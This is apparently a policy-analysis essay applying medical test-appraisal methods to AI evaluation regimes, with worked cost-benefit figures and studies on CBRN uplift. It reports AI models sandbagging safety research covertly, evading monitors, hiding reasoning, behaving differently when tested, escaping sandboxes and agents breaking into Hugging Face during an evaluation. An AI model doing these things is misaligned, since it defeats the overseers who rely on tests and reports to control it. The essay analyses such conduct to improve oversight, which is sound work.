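Amazon fixed a model before release because of a study it ran with an outside firm, Nemesys Insights. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, which tested whether the model helped people with little relevant training to plan chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. The 527 participants wrote plans with the model or with ordinary internet search. Experts then graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the model.

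The model gave material help only with radiological plans. Amazon updated its content filter and added training data aimed at the weaknesses the study had found. When the team repeated the test, the model stayed below the threshold.

An evaluation regime is supposed to produce this sequence, but the evidence that the repair worked is weaker because the article gives no figures for the second test. Amazon had also trained the model against the specific weaknesses the first test found, so passing the same kind of test again is less convincing than passing a different kind.

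A much smaller Anthropic trial had only eight to ten people in each group. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high on a bioweapons task as those who did not. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's trials contributed to its 2025 decision to put the model under stricter safety rules.

To choose a repair, a developer needs to know both what the model could do without safeguards and whether the safeguards work. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski et al., 2025) illustrates this with two older OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o. Both answered 70–75% of questions about hazardous chemistry correctly, so they would have looked about equally dangerous on a test of knowledge alone. But when the researchers rewrote the questions as dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than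 15%.

Most of what we know about these decisions comes from the developers, who have little reason to announce that they found a danger and released the model anyway. These cases therefore show that results can change decisions, but not how often they do. Assuming that every failed AI test stops a release would repeat the troponin modellers' convenient assumption about treatment.

### What would have happened anyway

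To calculate the harm Anthropic averted, we would need to know what would have happened if it had released Mythos Preview to everyone in April. Nobody can observe that, and competition makes it harder to estimate. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. By October, the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting flaws.

Suppose, with invented figures, that attackers who got such a model would use it to break into 100 organisations. If a rival releases an equivalent model after eight months, and defenders have fixed 30% of the relevant flaws by then, the restriction averts 30 break-ins and delays the other 70 by eight months. If the rival needs only two months and defenders have fixed 8%, the restriction averts eight and delays 92 by two months. Delaying break-ins has some value, but it would be wrong to claim that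 the restriction prevented all 100.

Even 30 may be too high, because defenders had other tools. In three weeks, businesses used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general release, to fix more than 2,100 flaws in their own code. The number of duplicates on Anthropic's open-source list also rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November. VulnCheck attributes the rise to other people finding and fixing the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Some duplicates may be repeats within Anthropic's own list, but where VulnCheck is right, somebody would have fixed the flaw without Mythos.

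Some developers use a similar comparison to justify releasing a model. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that anyone can download and rates its risk as "Limited", meaning that it adds no material danger compared with similar open models. An economist would also leave out risk that exists anyway, but if every developer reasons like this, risk can rise a long way in small steps. For example, if developers treat any increase below 5% as immaterial, ten of them could each add 4% in turn without breaking the rule, and the total risk would rise by 48%.

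### Experiments with novices

The strongest experiments on whether AI helps people do harm come from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked in a real laboratory, with almost no instruction, on tasks that resemble building a virus from its genetic code.

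Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%), a ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). So few people succeeded that the trial could have detected only a very large effect. For an 80% chance of a significant result, AI would have had to raise the success rate from 6.6% to roughly 20%. There were also signs of a smaller benefit. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. An analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement, though the data were also consistent with no effect.

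A lack of hands-on skill, which a chatbot can't supply, may explain less of the novices' failure than some people concluded. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' chats and laboratory notebooks. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA, which they could do on a computer. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group had requested the right materials, and only 12 of them (21%) then succeeded in the laboratory. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones, often after bad advice from the AI. Only 29 had used a combination and method that could work, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%. Newer models no longer make several of these mistakes, so the trial's result may already be out of date.

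Zhang and colleagues tested biology skills on a computer. With AI, their 57 novices were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets of questions that experts had also answered. AI models working alone often did better than the novices who used AI.

| | Hong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Gupta and colleagues |
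| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 153 | 57 | 527 |
| Task | Laboratory work over eight weeks | Biology problems on a computer, for up to 13 hours | Written attack plans, in one or two sessions |
| Random assignment | Yes | For some participants | Not described, though the article calls the study a randomised trial |
| Main result | No significant difference in completing the core tasks | Much higher accuracy with AI | Material help with radiological plans but not biological ones |

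The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing results from such different kinds of study. The first two columns differ in much the same way as an accuracy study and an outcome trial can in medicine.

All three studies measure the hazard, not the effect of an evaluation regime. To measure that effect, researchers would need a third group that used the same model with the safeguards the regime required. If 25% of novices succeeded with an unprotected model, 10% with a protected one and 5% with no AI, the safeguards would have removed three-quarters of the added ability. Amazon's second test comes closest to this. Zhang and colleagues offer a less encouraging clue, since 89.6% of their participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

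Laboratory trials are also slow. Hong and colleagues published their results six months after the last session, by which time developers had released newer models. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* says rigorous long-term studies do not fit commercial release schedules, and recommends running trials every six months to check whether quicker tests are reliable. It considers a shortage of skilled staff a bigger obstacle than cost. Developers will still have to decide whether to release most models before trials of those models finish.

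### Risk models built on expert judgement

Laboratory success rates do not tell us how many people AI might kill. Someone also has to estimate how many people would attempt an attack, and how much damage a successful one would do. A simple risk model multiplies the estimates:

Expected harm per year = attempts × chance of success × damage per success

Testing an AI model mainly helps estimate the chance that an attack would succeed. Historical data help only a little with the rest of the risk estimate. Gupta and colleagues cite a database of 89 biological plots in which someone apparently meant to release an agent. The plotters used an agent in 23 of them, and none caused as many as 100 casualties. With so few cases, modellers have to ask experts for estimates.

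Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed 30 forecasters with good track records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The researchers asked for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. They also asked how the answer would change if a future laboratory trial found that AI helped novices more. The median answers were:

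- 0.3% if 5% of novices with AI succeeded
- 0.7% if 25% succeeded
- 1.3% if 50% succeeded

By the forecasters' estimates, a fivefold rise in novices' success only about doubles the risk. These estimates fit a simple model with a fixed risk of 0.2%, from sources such as laboratory accidents and experts, plus 0.1% that rises in proportion to novices' success. At five times the success rate, the model gives 0.2% + 0.5% = 0.7%. At ten times, it gives 1.2%, close to the forecasters' 1.3%. A regime that stops AI from helping novices can reduce only the part that rises, unless it also covers AI's help to experts.

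At $1 trillion per outbreak, an increase in annual risk from 0.3% to 0.7% adds $4 billion a year to the expected damage. A regime that prevented half of the increase would be worth $2 billion a year before subtracting its costs.

These figures don't deserve much trust. In the first survey, a quarter of the respondents put the risk of an outbreak at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more. At $1 trillion per outbreak, those two risks imply expected losses of $50 million and $10 billion a year. The respondents also expected 27% of the AI group in the laboratory trial to succeed, but only 5.2% did. The virologists' median guess was 40%, though the groups were too small for a reliable comparison. Learning the result lowered the median forecast of an outbreak only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

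A risk model can still be useful because people who disagree can see which estimate they disagree about. But the forecasters did not estimate how much risk an evaluation regime removes, so an appraisal would have to add that figure as an assumption.

### When a pass misleads

Unlike a tumour examined by a radiologist, an AI model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, so that it passes the test and causes harm later.

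OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it. OpenAI linked the behaviour to the model's ethical doubts about the work. This is different from hiding a dangerous ability during a test, but it shows that a model can hold back without its developer noticing. It also matters to evaluators who use AI in their own work, as Anthropic did when it had Claude review millions of transcripts.

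In December, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and that they can better control what their written reasoning shows when asked to. Testers read this reasoning partly to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested. Wijk and colleagues relied on such reasoning to explain why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a similar investigation could be much harder with a model that writes down less.

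Suppose 50 of every 1,000 models are dangerous, and a test has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Of the 860 models that pass, five are dangerous, or 0.6%. If dangerous models behave well enough during testing to reduce the sensitivity to 30%, 890 models pass and 35 of them are dangerous, or 3.9%. The developer then learns very little from a pass, since 5% of the models were dangerous to begin with.

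A test that misses many dangerous models can be worse than no test if developers relax their safeguards after a pass. Suppose there are 50 dangerous models, and each would cause $100 million of damage without safeguards. If developers don't test and keep safeguards that prevent 80% of the damage, the models cause $1 billion of damage. If developers instead test, hold back every model that fails and remove the safeguards from every model that passes, the damage is $500 million when the test catches 90% of the dangerous models, but $3.5 billion when it catches 30%.

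Repeating a similar test may not help, because a model that recognised the first one may recognise the second too. Testers could measure part of the problem by training some models to hide an ability and checking how often other testers, who don't know which models were trained this way, find it. That would give a sensitivity for deliberately hidden abilities, though a model that learned to hide an ability without being deliberately trained to might do it differently.

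*Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that a successor to Mythos Preview was less inclined to break out of restricted environments in controlled tests. This result is reassuring only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it.

### Harm before release

A rule that blocks the release of dangerous models can't prevent harm that happens earlier. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* made this point in January 2025. Before release, thieves could steal a model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue its own goals during training or internal use. METR compared powerful models to dangerous pathogens, which laboratories have to secure long before anyone makes a product from them. It recommended testing models for dangerous abilities before a company's staff start using them widely.

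A release rule would not have stopped two of the incidents in 2026. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and one of Anthropic's incidents involved a research model that the company had not released. Anthropic also had its Mythos-class models from February, about two months before it announced that it was withholding Mythos Preview from the public, so any danger from theft or internal use had already begun by then.

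Anthropic came closer to METR's advice in the autumn, when it limited internal use of one model and postponed training another. An appraisal should therefore cover the whole period in which a model exists. A regime that tests models only shortly before release may get credit for careful decisions about releasing them to the public while missing most of the risk inside the company.

### Two readings of the near misses

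Supporters of evaluation can point out that Anthropic recognised a dangerous hacking ability before the public had access to it, and defenders got a head start. Amazon also found and repaired a weakness. Even the break-ins, which did fairly little harm, served as a warning, and developers have since tightened their monitoring.

Sceptics can cite many of the same events against the claim that evaluations avert harm. The break-ins happened because developers were running tests, and Anthropic found its own cases only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. Most of the open-source flaws on Anthropic's list were still unfixed when a rival nearly caught up. If there has been no disaster yet, that may be because few people have tried to cause one.

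The supporters seem to have the better case on finding dangerous abilities, and the sceptics on controlling models during testing. Neither side can say how much harm evaluation has averted, because a near miss is evidence of both a danger and a successful defence. If developers report more near misses, it could be because testers have become better at finding problems or because models have become more dangerous.

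Breast screening programmes count interval cancers, the ones that appear after a normal result. An AI regime could similarly count the dangerous abilities and behaviours that come to light within a year after a model passes its tests. If testers caught nine dangerous models and one more emerged later, they would have found 90% of the known cases, but if 21 more emerged, they would have found 30%. Nobody seems to publish such a count for AI models.

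## A worked appraisal of an AI evaluation regime

A committee deciding whether to approve an AI evaluation regime would need to weigh the costs of testing and delay against the harm averted in a single calculation. No published appraisal of such a regime appears to do this, although several come close.

### The nearest published work

Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), which the UK government commissioned, is probably the nearest official appraisal. It compares a central AI regulator and changes to the rules that existing regulators apply with a baseline of no new regulation. It estimates the costs of banned products, compliance work and the regulators themselves in money terms, and suggests that greater consumer trust could offset some of them. But Frontier Economics could not quantify the benefit of preventing harm at the time and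 described it only in words, so ministers can't use the report to calculate whether the total benefits exceed the costs.

Two theoretical models from 2026 do include harm, but they deal with how to release an AI model and leave out the cost of testing it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares four policies, from controlled access to letting anyone download the model with hardly any safeguards. Each policy is best for some inputs, and how often it is best depends strongly on the ranges chosen for the 13 inputs. In *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a developer decides how long cyber defenders should have a model before everyone else gets it. Releasing it to defenders and attackers at once does not help the defenders, who must build, test and ship a repair and wait for people to install it, while an attacker needs only a working exploit. Landolt and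 colleagues weigh the defenders' gain against the cost of later release, but they have no measurement of that cost, so they try a range of values.

An official appraisal could come from the United States, where federal agencies must analyse the costs and benefits of rules that affect the economy by more than about $200 million in any year. The 2026 testing framework is voluntary, so this duty probably does not apply to it. Even a mandatory rule might not lead to a useful calculation. According to *Could regulatory cost-benefit analysis stop frontier AI*, many of these analyses are a few pages of discussion that officials write after the rule, and courts usually accept benefits described only in words if the agency gives a reason.

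### A reference case for AI regimes

To compare one regime with another, a committee would need a reference case, as NICE does. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* describes a regime that could serve as the first subject: mandatory, independent evaluation of every leading model before its release in the United States, with further checks afterwards. A reference case for it might look like this:

| Item | Standard method |
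| --- | --- |
| Decision | Whether to require independent tests of leading models and hold back any model that fails until its developer has repaired it |
| Comparator | What developers would do without the requirement, including their own tests and voluntary delays |
| Perspective | Everyone affected, in any country, with a separate result for the country that pays |
| Time horizon | From a model's first use inside the company until equally capable models are widely available, plus the lasting effects of any harm in that period |
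| Outcomes | Deaths, injuries and financial losses averted, and benefits that users lose by waiting |
| Side effects | Break-ins and leaks during testing, rushed work, and weaker safeguards after a pass |
| Gains and losses | Separate totals for possible victims, users, cyber defenders, developers and taxpayers |

People will probably argue most about the comparator, because developers already test their models and sometimes hold them back. The time horizon ends when equally capable models are widely available, because holding one model back no longer protects anyone after that point.

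Rushed work is on the list because a legal requirement changes how people behave near a release date. *Attaching requirements to model releases* argues that any work that must be done before a release comes under huge pressure to finish on time, whatever the effect on its quality. A committee that relied on an unhurried research study would then overestimate the test's sensitivity in practice.

### The net benefit of one release

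For a single release, the net benefit of the regime is:

Net benefit = p·Se·a·L − C − t·V − h·V·[p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)] − S

The structure resembles that of the formula for a medical test, except that the main harm of a false alarm is delay. All the values below are invented.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| p | Chance that the model would cause serious harm if its developer released it as planned | varies |
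| L | Loss if it did | $10 billion |
| Se | Share of dangerous models that the tests flag | 0.6 |
| Sp | Share of harmless models that the tests clear | 0.9 |
| a | Share of the loss that acting on a warning prevents | 0.5 |
| C | Cost of testing | $5 million |
| t | Weeks of testing on the critical path | 0.5 or 4 |
| V | Value of one week of release, compared with the best available alternative | $50 million |
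| h | Weeks for which the developer holds the model after a warning | 6 |
| S | Expected harm from the testing itself | 0 |

The first term is the expected harm averted. The expression in square brackets is the chance that the tests flag the model, rightly or wrongly. Every flagged model waits another six weeks.

Suppose that 3% of models are dangerous and testing adds half a week. Of 1,000 models, 30 are dangerous and the tests flag 18 of them. They also flag 97 of the 970 harmless ones, so more than five harmless models wait for every dangerous one caught. Per release, the sum is:

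$90m − $5m − $25m − $34.5m = $25.5m

The people who gain are mostly not the people who lose. Possible victims gain $90 million on average, though most never know it. Users and developers lose $59.5 million by waiting, and whoever funds the tests pays $5 million.

Setting the net benefit to zero gives the chance of harm above which the regime pays:

p = [C + t·V + h·V·(1 − Sp) + S] / [Se·a·L − h·V·(Se + Sp − 1)]

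| Loss from a dangerous model | Half a week of testing | Four weeks of testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 billion | 40% | never |
| $10 billion | 2.1% | 8.2% |
| $100 billion | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Cutting time on the critical path from four weeks to half a week reduces the risk at which the regime breaks even to about a quarter of its previous level, without any improvement in the tests. For the same reason, a slower but better test is often not worth its cost. If four weeks of testing raised sensitivity from 0.6 to 0.9, the extra three and a half weeks would cost $175 million per release and would be worth it only if p exceeded about 12%, or about 1.2% with a loss of $100 billion.

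A committee should also consider holding every model for six weeks and adding safeguards without testing the models first. If those safeguards prevented half the loss, this would beat the half-week test once p passed about 11%, for the same reason that doctors sometimes treat everybody when a disease is common. But safeguards added without knowing what is wrong with a model would probably prevent less.

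### Which unknowns decide the result

The next table starts from p = 3% and half a week of testing and changes one value at a time until the net benefit reaches zero.

| Quantity | Starting value | The regime stops paying |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of serious harm | 3% | below 2.1% |
| Loss | $10 billion | below $7.2 billion |
| Share of loss prevented | 0.5 | below 0.36 |
| Sensitivity | 0.6 | below 0.42 |
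| Specificity | 0.9 | below 0.81 |
| Weeks of testing on the critical path | 0.5 | above 1.0 |
| Weekly value of release | $50 million | above $71 million |
| Weeks held after a warning | 6 | above 10.4 |
| Cost of testing | $5 million | above $30.5 million |
| Harm from testing | 0 | above $25.5 million |

The cost of testing is the best-known quantity and matters least, since it would have to rise sixfold to change the result. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* argues that official estimates of compliance costs are systematically too low, on the grounds that language models predicted much higher ones. Those predictions are weak evidence of what companies spend. Even if AEI is right, compliance costs would have to be several times the official figures to change the result in a case like this one.

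The chance of harm, the loss and the share prevented matter far more, and estimates of them can easily be wrong by a factor of two. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of damage a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. If an AI model raised that damage by 2% for one year, the loss would be $10 billion at the central estimate, but $2 billion or $20 billion at the ends of the interval. The regime is worth its cost only if the loss is above $7.2 billion, so uncertainty about current cybercrime damage is enough to change the answer, even if everyone agrees on how much AI would add to it.

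Averages can also hide large differences between models. Suppose 40 leading models come out each year. Ten of them are unusually capable at hacking or biology and have a 10% chance of causing serious harm, while the other 30 have a chance of about 0.7%. The average is still 3%. Testing all 40 has a net benefit of about $1 billion a year. Testing only the ten raises that to $2.25 billion, because each test of a low-risk model loses about $41 million, mostly through delay. A cheap way to sort models by risk before testing could therefore be worth more than a better test.

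### What better evidence would be worth

A committee can use the same figures to decide which research it should pay for. Each row below gives one unknown quantity two equally likely values and keeps everything else at its starting value.

| Unknown | Possible values | Net benefit per release | Value of knowing, per release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of loss prevented | 0.1 or 0.9 | −$46.5m or $97.5m | $23.25m |
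| Chance of serious harm | 1% or 5% | −$31.5m or $82.5m | $15.75m |
| Weeks of testing on the critical path | 0 or 1 | $50.5m or $0.5m | nothing |
| Cost of testing | $1m or $9m | $29.5m or $21.5m | nothing |

The first two unknowns are worth studying because the lower value of either would make the committee reject a regime it would otherwise approve. With 40 releases a year, learning the share of loss prevented would be worth up to $930 million a year.

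To estimate the share prevented, researchers could have new testers attack repaired models with methods the repair team had never seen. They could also record how soon people got the same dangerous help from another model. Such a study would probably cost a tiny fraction of $930 million.

### Lives and money in one unit

One objection to borrowing from medicine is that AI harms have no common unit like the QALY. An AI model might help someone steal savings, shut down a hospital or start an epidemic, and only some of those harms are to health.

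Most of the appraisal can be done in money, because governments already put a monetary value on preventing deaths. US agencies use about $10 million per life. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left, that is $250,000 per year of life, several times NICE's threshold of £20,000 to £30,000. The American figure reflects what people would pay to reduce their own risk of dying. It suits an AI regime better than NICE's threshold does, since the regime would not be funded from a health service's budget. The choice between the two values can determine the result of the appraisal. A model that caused the deaths of 1,000 such people would cause a loss of $10 billion by the American method and £0.8 billion to £1.2 billion by NICE's.

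Lawmakers have already roughly compared lives with money. As Anterola and colleagues explain, laws in California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. At $10 million per death, 50 deaths come to $500 million, so the two limits differ by only a factor of two.

Valuing harms in money still leaves some out, such as unfair refusals of jobs or the loss of political freedom. A committee can list these harms and ask how large they would have to be for the regime to be worthwhile. If p were 2%, the example regime would lose $3 million per release, and the members could discuss whether its unpriced benefits were worth that much. The lack of a unit is a bigger problem when preventing the unpriced harms is the main reason for the regime.

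### Losses that swamp the average

L is an average over everything a dangerous model might do, and a single unlikely outcome can account for most of it. Suppose 99% of dangerous models would cause $5 billion of damage and 1% would cause $505 billion. The average is then $10 billion, as in the example. Without the $505 billion outcome, which would occur in three releases out of 10,000, the regime would lose about $20 million per release instead of gaining $25.5 million.

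Counting the risk of human extinction makes this problem much worse. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion. A regime that costs $64.5 million per release would pay for itself by lowering the chance of everyone's death by one in 53 million. No study could detect such a change, so the committee would have to approve any regime whose supporters claimed even a tiny effect.

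*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) shows that enormous stakes need not lead to this conclusion. It treats extinction as an ordinary risk to the lives of people now alive. At the value of a statistical life usually used in the United States, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's output per person. But the right amount to spend also depends on how much of the risk the money removes.

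In Jones's baseline, AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone about ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. That share falls to 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Giving some weight to future generations raises the share to 29.5%.

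Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values for the main inputs. On average, the best spending was 8.1% of GDP a year, but in 33.1% of the runs it was zero. His approximate rule is that society should spend nothing if this product is below 1:

share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove × years of spending × value of the lives at stake

The last item is the expected value, in years of GDP, of the lives that could be lost to the removable risk. In the baseline, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3. If the initial risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and the best spending would be zero. A committee can therefore take extinction seriously and still reject a regime because it reduces the risk too little. Jones had to assume how effective spending would be, and the evidence on AI evaluation is also weakest on effectiveness.

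Other economists reach similar conclusions about the stakes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, finds that even if the risk of an AI catastrophe is about 1%, society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid it. They infer that the world invests far too little in AI safety. But the 10% figure assumes that the spending would eliminate the risk, which no one can guarantee. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already supports much more spending on catastrophic risks, without appealing to the interests of distant generations. This is a good reason to have a large safety budget, but it does not help a committee choose between two testing regimes.

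Very large QALY estimates can also be used to argue for developing AI quickly. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses QALYs to compare developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, with risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. According to the summary *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, he counts only people now alive and assumes they could live about 1,400 years if all went well. Someone with 40 years left would then gain life expectancy from any gamble with less than a 97% chance of death. Most people would surely refuse to take that gamble on everyone's behalf, so adding up QALYs is a poor guide at this scale. Bostrom's fuller models still support a brief pause before full deployment, though he warns that badly designed pauses can do harm.

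A committee could avoid putting a price on extinction by fixing what society is willing to give up and then seeking the largest reduction in risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) takes this approach to dividing a developer's computing power among customers, more capable models and safety research. In its scenario, a regulator lets customers lose 11.5% of the services they would have received over 18 months, equal to about two months of service. Moving that computing power to safety research early on lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. These probabilities are judgements, as Gan says. But a similar method could rank testing regimes by how much risk each removes per week of delay, and ministers would set the limit on delay much as they now set NICE's threshold.

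Where money values are unavoidable, the committee should see the result with and without catastrophes, so that it is clear what people disagree about. In the example, when only ordinary harms are counted, the regime's benefits fall about $20 million short of its costs per release. Including a $505 billion catastrophe would make up the difference if the regime lowered the probability of that catastrophe by at least one in 25,000. People will disagree about whether it does.

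### No reference standard

Doctors can check a scan against a biopsy, but nobody can check p in a similar way. A dangerous model that stays unreleased never causes the harm, and one that is released may cause none because no capable criminal happens to use it. Without such a check, sensitivity and specificity have no firm meaning.

Medicine has partial answers to this, including statistical methods for conditions with no reference standard. A committee also doesn't need an exact figure. In the example, it only needs to know whether the tests catch more than 42% of dangerous models. Testers could get some idea of that by looking for abilities that other researchers had deliberately hidden.

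The harder difficulty, for which medical appraisal has no good remedy, is that a model may behave differently during tests. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) recommends borrowing from the economics of monitoring and testing, where the person being examined may also have reasons to mislead. It warns that any particular theoretical model is likely to leave out something important and mislead the people who rely on it. In this appraisal, if half the dangerous AI models hid their abilities so well that the tests caught only one in ten of them, overall sensitivity would fall from 60% to 35%, and the regime would lose about $10 million per release. The models that hide best might also be the most dangerous, in which case the loss would be larger.

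### Few releases instead of many patients

Thousands of patients may take a medical test each year, so luck mostly evens out. With only 40 AI releases a year, a 3% chance that each model is dangerous and a sensitivity of 60%, the tests would catch no dangerous model in nearly half of all years. Testing would still cost about $2.4 billion in each of those years, mainly in delay, and it would be hard to persuade anyone that the money was well spent.

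Learning p from experience would also take a long time. If 40 untested releases caused no serious harm, the true chance could still be as high as 7%. To show with 95% confidence that it was below the break-even figure of 2.1%, researchers would need about 140 harmless releases in a row, which would take three and a half years. By then the models would be so different that the early releases might provide very little evidence about them.

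Rare diseases cause similar trouble. NICE's *HealthTech programme manual* (2025) lets a committee consider a condition's rarity and how realistic it is to expect better evidence. The manual prefers formal methods for collecting numbers from experts. For AI, the committee could also ask forecasters about smaller, more frequent incidents and give more weight to those who had predicted these well. This would improve the estimate of p but not make it a measured frequency, since forecasters who are right about minor fraud may still be wrong about an epidemic.

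### Benefits that cross borders

A country that tests AI models pays for protection that people elsewhere enjoy. Suppose its residents are 25% of the possible victims and 30% of the users, and it pays for all the testing. In the example, its own account per release is:

0.25 × $90m − 0.30 × $59.5m − $5m = −$0.35m

A national treasury counting only its own country's benefits would reject a regime that is worth $25.5 million to the world. If four countries shared the cost of testing, that country would gain $3.4 million per release. NICE has less of this problem because most of the patients and the budget belong to one health service. For AI, the remedy is a treaty or a cost-sharing agreement, and an appraisal can at least show each country what it would gain from joining.

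Borders also affect how much harm the regime prevents. In the baseline, Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers who can't get a restricted model take about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, perhaps by theft or from a foreign developer, while ordinary defenders take 1.43 years. Under these assumptions, 61% of those attackers and 50% of the defenders have a substitute after one year, so a long restriction could leave defenders worse equipped than the people attacking them. In the worked example, the regime is no longer worthwhile if substitutes undo more than about 28% of the protection it would otherwise give.

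### Appraisals that arrive late

A full NICE appraisal takes more than six months. In Gan's scenario, only 18 months separate AI that can automate coding from AI that outperforms the best human experts at everything. A committee that appraised each model separately would usually finish after the next model had come out.

It should therefore appraise the regime and leave individual models to the testers. NICE already issues a single recommendation for a group of products when the scope defines them as a class, and its assessors may use evidence on earlier versions of a product if they explain why it still applies. An AI committee could approve a rule and specify the limits within which it is worthwhile, and a small staff could update the inputs every quarter. If the value of a week's release rose above $71 million in the example, the staff would know that the half-week test was no longer worthwhile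 and could ask for a faster one. This works while models change gradually. A sudden jump in ability would make old estimates of both sensitivity and loss unreliable when the committee most needed them.

### Approving a regime while the evidence comes in

Several of these objections are mainly about missing evidence, and NICE's conditional recommendations are a way to act before that evidence exists. They suit AI evaluation regimes fairly well because the regime itself would produce much of the evidence. Outsiders need independent tests to count warnings, false alarms and days of delay.

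Suppose the committee approved the half-week version for 18 months, covering 60 releases. The trial period would cost society about $1.9 billion if the true chance of harm is 1%, and bring a net benefit of about $5 billion if it is 5%. If the two are equally likely, approval is worth about $1.5 billion, before counting the value of what the committee learns. The committee could improve the odds of a net benefit by starting with the most capable models, as NICE sometimes does when it phases in a technology for the patients who would benefit most.

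NICE wants greater confidence before conditional approval if the costs would be hard to recover. A testing office can close and its staff can find other work, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. This difference favours approving a short test early, but not a long mandatory delay, because users cannot recover the weeks they lose.

The conditions would need to specify what evidence to collect. Testers should publish how many models they flagged, how many days each test delayed release, what the developer changed, and which dangers came to light within a year of a model passing. A separate group should try to defeat the developer's fixes, and some developers or types of model should be randomly assigned to join later than others, as in a stepped-wedge trial.

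NICE also asks whether studies already under way would settle the question without its help, and it allows use during the trial period only while companies are collecting the promised evidence. An AI regime would need an equally firm rule, because developers might not want the dangers measured, nor the testing office its own usefulness. The simplest rule would be a law that ends the testing requirement after 18 months unless an independent body has published the results.
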